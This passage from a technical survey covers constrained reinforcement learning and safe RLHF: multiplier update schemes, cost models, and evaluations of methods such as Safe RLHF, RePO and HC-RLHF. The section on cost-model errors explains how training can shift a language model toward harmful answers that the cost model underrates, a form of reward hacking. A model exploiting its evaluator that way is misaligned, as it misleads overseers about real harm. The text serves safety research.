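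PID control may have raised the multiplier too slowly there. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with proportional and integral coefficients of 0.0001 and no derivative term. If the multiplier changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates. A constant excess of 17.5 would raise the multiplier from 1 to only about 4 over the run, below the best fixed weight of 4.67. In the four-arm example, a small step size also kept the learner on the most harmful arm for thousands of rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence against PID control in general, but they show that a common setting can fail badly when the limit gets tighter.

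The best fixed weight did not always produce the intended cost. On PointCircle1 at a limit of 25, the cost was only 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in the estimated frontier. A jump like the one between B and D could contribute to such an error, because some seeds near the jump would end with a low cost and others with a high one. Averaging them would give a smooth curve that no single run follows.

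Averaging over seeds can also hide violations, much as net violation hides them over rounds. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed weight had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so at least one run must have been far above the limit. The basic loop for the four arms gives the same result every time when the means are known, but two runs that train a network with the same settings can give very different results. A low average cost therefore doesn't protect a user who deploys the network from only one run. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that must be met.

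They also recommend testing every method at several limits, including at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. For PointButton1, they suggest limits of 50 and 150. Where the frontier is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces the achievable reward, but it doesn't necessarily make the task harder to learn.

### A moving target for the cost

Several groups proposed steadier multipliers in 2026. Each group ran its own comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing.

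*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from engineering, to the training process. ADRC treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it continuously and cancels it. In training, this disturbance includes noise and the effects of changes in the policy.

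The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that moves gradually from the initial cost x₀ to the limit. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target at time t is

τ + (x₀ − τ)(1 + kt)e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed. With x₀ = 60, τ = 25 and k = 0.1, the target is about 51 at t = 10 and 26 at t = 50. This avoids a sudden rise in the multiplier at the beginning, but it deliberately accepts costs above the limit during that time.

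Substituting the disturbance estimate into the control rule leaves a PID controller that measures errors from the moving target, plus a correction for the target's curvature. With a constant target and fixed coefficients, the method is therefore ordinary PID control, so its improvement over PID must come from the moving target and the formula that adapts the coefficients to recent costs. On the RacecarGoal task, removing either part raised the share of training episodes above the limit, from 33% for the full method to 54% without the adaptive coefficients and 65% without the moving target. The share for PID was 79%.

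The main comparison used PPO with five seeds. The table gives the percentage of training episodes above the limit.

| Task | Gradient | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9 | 70.8 | 47.3 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all four tasks, but it still exceeded the limit in half of the episodes on CarButton. PID was worse than the gradient update on two tasks, which is consistent with the mixed results of Spoor and colleagues. The gradient update had fewer violations than ADRC with two other learning algorithms on RacecarButton.

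Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in the average cost. These figures match the improvement over PID on RacecarGoal with a single tuned setting. Changing one coefficient from 0.01 to 1 in that test raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so the method still needs tuning.

Part of the improvement comes from lower costs overall. On Hopper, with a different learning algorithm, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, while the average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the reward from 1,448 to 1,081.

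### Replacing an on-off response

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a flaw in the dual problem. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the multiplier λ that minimises λ(τ − c) jumps from 0 to its cap as c crosses the limit τ. Gradient updates avoid this jump by taking small steps, but they can still oscillate.

Their method, SDLA, instead chooses the λ that minimises

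T ln E[e^((R − λC)/T)] + λ(τ − c) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the total reward and cost of an episode, E is the average over episodes, and T and β are positive constants. The squared term makes the solution unique and lets it change continuously with the costs. The first term gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised score. A simple search finds the solution for each batch, so the multiplier needs no step size.

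If every episode has the same cost c, the solution is λ = β(2c − τ), or 0 if this is negative. With the default β = 0.1 and a limit of τ = 25, the multiplier λ is 0 up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit. The learner therefore faces a penalty well before it exceeds the limit, and even earlier if the most rewarding episodes are also the most costly.

The four arms show what β has to do. Suppose each play is one episode with exactly its arm's mean reward and cost. A learner can keep to a mix of B and D only at λ = 1, and SDLA produces this multiplier when

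c = (τ + 1/β)/2.

The cost is 0.4 with β = 2.5, as it should be, but only 0.25 with β = 10. With the default of 0.1, the multiplier never exceeds 0.08, and the learner plays D throughout. The default suits tasks with costs in the tens, but not tasks with costs between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, in which the β that gives the exact optimum depends on λ*. A designer who doesn't know λ* has to rely on their bounds on the excess cost and the lost reward, or on trial and error.

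Yu and colleagues tested SDLA with PPO on speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds.

| Task and method | Average change in λ per update | Updates above the limit | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, gradient | 0.0075 | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant, SDLA | 0.0865 | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d, gradient | 0.0115 | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d, SDLA | 0.1154 | 13.0% | 1.41 |

The gradient rows show the repeated violations expected from the bandit analysis. On Ant, the final average cost was 22.5, within the limit, even though the learner had exceeded the limit in more than a third of its updates. SDLA reduced the number and size of the violations, but its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update, so a steadier cost doesn't require a steadier multiplier. The reward on Ant was almost the same, at 3,200 compared with 3,206.

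An early penalty alone does not explain the improvement. One variant also starts its penalty at half the limit when costs are constant, but does not adjust to the current average cost. It exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, SDLA was the only method whose average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings. The results for the other methods came from archived runs. In the easiest version of the Armament Burden task, where the cost limit was 50, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. Since SDLA earned more than twice as much within the same limit, PID must have been far from the best feasible reward. A likely reason is that, unlike in the basic loop with known means, the penalty affects what the network learns during training, so a badly timed penalty can leave it with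 a poor policy even if the final cost is right.

### A multiplier for every state

A limit on the expected total cost allows a robot to enter a dangerous state occasionally if it incurs little cost elsewhere. A stricter version requires every state on the path to be safe. This corresponds roughly to limiting the cost of every arm played, but with continuous states it creates infinitely many constraints, each with its own multiplier. A second neural network can take the state as input and return the multiplier.

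Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a multiplier network makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier for a hazardous state, it also raises the multipliers for similar states, some of which are safe. When the policy stops visiting a hazardous state, later training can erase the correct penalty there.

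Gradient updates to the network's parameters also change the multiplier by the wrong amount. For example, a network might have one parameter w and output λ = w². At w = 3, a violation of 0.1 and a step size of 1 should raise λ from 9 to 9.1. The gradient update changes w to 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.6, which makes λ almost 13. At w = 0.1, the same violation should raise λ from 0.01 to 0.11, but the update raises it to only about 0.014.

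Their method, ALaM, first calculates the value that each multiplier should have and then trains the network to reproduce it. If F(x) is the expected discounted number of future violations from state x, the value is

max{0, λ(x) + ρF(x)},

where ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty. The same penalty appears in the policy's objective, as in the augmented Lagrangian for a single limit, so the policy can react to a violation before the multiplier network catches up.

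The researchers combined ALaM with SAC and compared it with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds. In their plots, ALaM has the best overall balance of reward and cost. The ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lost reward. When the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but went back to updating the network with gradients, the oscillations increased again.

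The learned multipliers also made physical sense. At higher speeds, they were larger around obstacles, because the robot needed more room to brake, and smaller inside them, because it would leave sooner.

In practice, the researchers relaxed the theory's safety requirement, allowing F(x) to be as high as 0.1 so that policies would not become too cautious. With a discount factor of 0.99, this permits a 10% chance of one immediate violation or a certain violation about 230 steps ahead. The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave in the policy and that F(x) is convex for every state. Visit frequencies provide this kind of structure for a single limit, but Zhang and colleagues say the approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

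## Training language models under a cost limit

Fine-tuning a language model on whole responses can be treated as a contextual bandit problem. The prompt x is the context, each possible response y is an arm, and the model's probabilities π(y | x) are the mix. The model writes a response, gets a reward r(x, y) for helpfulness and a cost c(x, y) for harm, and then receives an unrelated prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note that the field has traditionally taken this single-step view. Training algorithms often treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, but the reward and cost still arrive only after the last token.

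This bandit has far too many arms to try each one, so the learner must generalise from the responses it has sampled. Nobody observes the reward or cost directly, so two more neural networks, a reward model and a cost model, estimate them.

### Scores learned from comparisons

To fit a reward model, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the more helpful one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

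1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A difference of 2 in reward, for example, means that 88% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A cost model is trained the same way, except that annotators choose the more harmful response.

Comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the choices equally well, so a limit of 0 has no meaning until something else fixes the zero point. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore also asked annotators whether each response was safe in every one of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Their cost model treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is 0. Training then pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and the costs of safe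 ones below it.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to combine constrained learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model on human comparisons. They first required every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the average instead:

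maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Training is a primal-dual loop with the multiplier update

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(c̄ − τ),

where c̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α is the step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes small multipliers slow to react. Suppose α = 0.04 and the average cost stays 2 above the limit. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 then takes more than 110 updates, while the basic primal-dual loop with the same step size would need 12. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore exceed the limit for a while before the penalty responds.

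When updating the language model, Dai and colleagues divide the penalised score by 1 + λ so that a high multiplier does not cause a large training step. The weights on reward and cost then add up to 1, as in constrained group relative policy optimisation.

The researchers applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses per prompt, annotators compared and labelled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and cost model before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

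Crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. Their ratings in paired comparisons imply that people would find the final model's response more helpful than Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80% of the time. This is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but each round also added new prompts and comparisons, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

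Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the results. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF on both measures. An untested weight, such as 1.5 or 3, might have done better.

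### What the KL term changes

The flaw in fixed weights is less serious here than for the four arms, because RLHF also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a constant β, which corresponds to the temperature in the earlier softmax. The best mix is again unique at each multiplier:

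π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp([r(x, y) − λc(x, y)]/β).

A designer who knew λ* could therefore use it as a fixed weight and get the best policy within the cost limit, provided training found the optimum. If Safe RLHF outperforms every fixed weight tested, then either nobody tested the right weight or changing the multiplier during training must have helped.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive how sensitive the result is to the weight. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of

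(average variance of cost among responses to the same prompt)/β.

In the four-arm example with a temperature of 0.1, the variance at the limit is about 0.044. A weight that is 0.02 too low therefore raises the cost by about 0.009, matching the earlier softmax calculation.

### Setting the price without retraining

The same formula lets a designer choose λ without changing the language model. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), Chittepu and colleagues use the frozen model to sample several responses to each prompt in a small set, and score them with the reward and cost models. They reweight these samples by the exponential in the formula to estimate the average cost at any λ, then find the value that meets the limit by repeatedly halving the search range. Halving works because the average cost changes gradually and never rises as λ increases. When a user asks a question, the model writes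 N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

For Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the search gave λ* = 0.6. Lower values broke the limit on the test prompts, while higher values met it but made the answers less helpful. The same pattern held for Qwen-2.5-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the limit changes, the designer only has to repeat the search. However, every answer requires N attempts, and the method cannot return a safe answer if none of them is safe.

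The theory is less exact than the results suggest. Picking the best of N candidates only approximates the policy in the formula, because the number of candidates, not β, determines how strongly the choice favours high scores. The bound on the error in λ is also extremely loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search range from 0 to 2, one term of the bound falls below 1 only after almost seven billion sampled responses per prompt. The evidence that a small sample is enough therefore comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

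*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the formula to avoid training separate reward and cost models. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula to express a reward through the probabilities of the model that is best for it, so one can fit the language model directly to comparisons. A cost limit makes this harder because annotators compare responses on helpfulness and on harm, but never on r − λc.

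Du and colleagues first train a model by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. Its probabilities reveal differences in reward. They then express a difference in cost as

Δc = (1/λ)[Δr − βΔ ln(π/π_ref)]

and fit a second model π to the harm comparisons. Suppose one response is better by 1 in reward but worse by 3 in cost, with λ = β = 1. Relative to the other response, the first model makes it e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, while the second makes it only e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as likely. The method repeats the second stage as λ changes.

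This approach trains two models, one fewer than Safe RLHF. Unlike SACPO, an earlier DPO method that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, it does not require λ* in advance. Du and colleagues report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than SACPO on the Safe RLHF data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. They describe the results as comparable to those of P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO without theoretical guarantees.

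### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed weight w, but apply it only to the part of the average cost above the limit:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − w max{0, E[c(x, y)] − τ}.

This avoids the flaw in the ordinary fixed weight even without a KL term. In the four-arm example with w = 2, an even mix of B and D scores 0.7, while B or D alone scores 0.5. The ordinary penalised score with the same weight would select A. The even mix is the unique optimum for any weight above λ* = 1, so a designer needs only a high enough weight, not the exact value of λ*.

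Pandit and colleagues also bound the excess cost at the optimum by R/w, where R is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can range from −R to R, the argument supports only 2R/w, because the best feasible reward may be as low as −R. The bound applies to an exact optimum, which training may not reach. Each update applies the full penalty if the average cost exceeds the limit and no penalty otherwise, so the learner can still swing between exceeding the limit and staying within it.

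The experiments do not show whether the fixed penalty itself helps, because the researchers also changed the cost model. Like Safe RLHF, the penalty has the weakness of limiting only the average cost.

### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this weakness "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though its second answer is harmful.

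Offsetting can be worse here than in the hospital example. A patient without a side effect leaves only 0.4 of the allowance unused, but a learned cost can fall far below zero. A model could therefore meet the limit by making its answers to easy prompts even safer, without improving its answers to dangerous ones. Keeping the cost between 0 and 1, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does, restricts this offsetting. With a limit of 0.1, at least nine answers with zero cost are needed to offset one with a cost of 1.

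Peng and colleagues replace each cost by max{0, c(x, y)} before averaging. The two answers in their example then count as 0 and 5, so the average excess is 2.5. During training, safe responses affect the language model only through their reward, while unsafe ones also receive a penalty weighted by λ. After each update, λ rises by an amount proportional to the average excess, up to a cap. It never falls, because safe responses no longer have negative costs.

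If the limit of 0.4 in the four-arm example applies to each outcome, every side effect exceeds it by 0.6, so the average excess is 0 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.36 for D. As λ rises, the learner switches from D to B at about 1.67 and from B to A at 2.5. If the cap on λ allows the switch to A, the reward falls to 0.2, compared with 0.7 under the average limit.

A language model may lose much less, because it can often give an answer that is both harmless and useful. Peng and colleagues tested their method, RePO, on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The first three columns of results come from the reward and cost models used to train RePO, and the last comes from GPT-4. The change in reward is relative to the starting model.

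| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
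| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, the cost model rated 23% of the responses as unsafe, but the safe responses offset them, so the average cost was well below 0. RePO reduced the unsafe share to 8.5% without lowering the average reward below that of the starting model. SACPO earned more reward on Llama-3.2-3B, but its average cost was above the limit.

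In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. Some remained, so RePO discourages individual violations without ruling them out.

### A safety test before release

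A model can also meet the average limit on its training prompts and exceed it on new ones. The 2025 method of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, HC-RLHF, addresses this by holding back some prompts for a final test. During training, it adds a margin to the estimated average cost, so that the model is likely to pass. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the held-back prompts:

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

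where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the permitted chance of error. If this bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a 10% chance of error, the margin is about 0.2. A model with a measured average cost of −0.1 would therefore fail at a limit of 0.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller language model, the method never returned a model above the limit. If its true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. On Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Both met the three looser limits, but Safe RLHF exceeded the two tightest.

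The guarantee applies to the average cost, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if users rephrase harmful requests or such requests become more common. They also fitted the cost model for HC-RLHF only to comparisons, so, unlike in Safe RLHF, their limit of 0 is not tied to annotators' safety labels.

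### When the cost model is wrong

All of these limits apply to estimated harm. For any language model π,

average real cost = average estimated cost + average error,

where the error is the real cost minus the estimate, averaged over π's own responses. Training keeps the first term on the right within the limit but can increase the second, because it favours responses that the cost model underrates.

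Suppose a model can give the same harmful advice in two styles, each with a reward of 0.9 and a real cost of 0.6. The cost model scores the first style correctly but scores the second at only 0.2. If the reference model uses the second style for 5% of such advice, the cost model's average error on that advice is 0.02. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for the best mix multiplies the odds of the second style by e⁴ ≈ 55. Its share rises to about 74%, and the average error rises to about 0.30.

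A larger test set would not reveal the problem, since the test relies on the same cost model. A stronger KL term would help. With β = 1, the share of the second style rises only to about 7% and the average error only to 0.03. But it would also keep the model close to the reference model, including its other faults. Refitting the cost model to new responses, as Dai and colleagues did in each round, gives annotators a chance to catch such errors.

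Even before this kind of drift, cost models make many mistakes. The cost models in *Safe RLHF* ranked about three quarters of the test comparisons correctly. They correctly classified 96% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the other two.

Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors when they applied a Safe RLHF cost model to new data. The model classified only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 to be safe. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the model's scores depend on words rather than meaning. In one example, the model assigned a high cost to a response that refused to help steal government data, apparently because the response contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

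They also blame the use of comparisons. If two safe responses differ slightly, the model has to give one of them a higher cost, possibly above 0. They argue that this gets worse with more responses, because k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. However, the formula that Dai and colleagues published counts both responses' labels again in every comparison, so the labels gain influence as fast as the comparisons do. The argument therefore explains the errors less well than it might seem to.

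Their cost model was trained only on safety labels, using 2,500 examples. It accepted 898 of 1,000 responses from the language model trained with it, but the experts judged 56 of those 898 to be unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier to supply the costs and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model. The two projects used different data and classifiers, so the best way to fit a cost model remains unclear.

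### Training scores and independent judges

Results from the cost model used in training show whether a method controls the predicted cost, but they provide little evidence about whether the method has exploited errors in those predictions. Checking for this requires judges that played no part in training.

RePO does well according to both the training cost model and GPT-4, but the two columns of safe responses in the table are not directly comparable because GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts. On Alpaca-7B, the training cost model rated Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 ranked them the other way around.

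*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports a larger safety advantage when its own cost model judges the responses than when humans do. On 120 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the cost model rated 106 of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Human judges compared the two methods on a wider set of 1,172 prompts. They considered the new method less harmful on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. They considered it more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503, with 67 ties.

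On 100 prompts, GPT-4 compared the responses of Llama-3.2-3B trained with HC-RLHF to those of Safe RLHF. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. With only 100 prompts, the difference in harmlessness could be partly due to chance.

In LARA's main evaluation, which used separate reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF project, the answers to 1,024 prompts became less harmful as λ rose. But when GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the answers from 1 to 10, its ratings for the best-of-N method hardly changed with λ. Safe RLHF scored better than LARA in both evaluations.

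Chittepu and colleagues attribute the flat ratings to the judge. Across all methods, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so its ratings may reflect general quality instead of two distinct properties. Alternatively, raising λ may have mainly improved features that cost models score favorably but that do not affect other judges' ratings. Human ratings of the same answers at several values of λ could help decide between these explanations.
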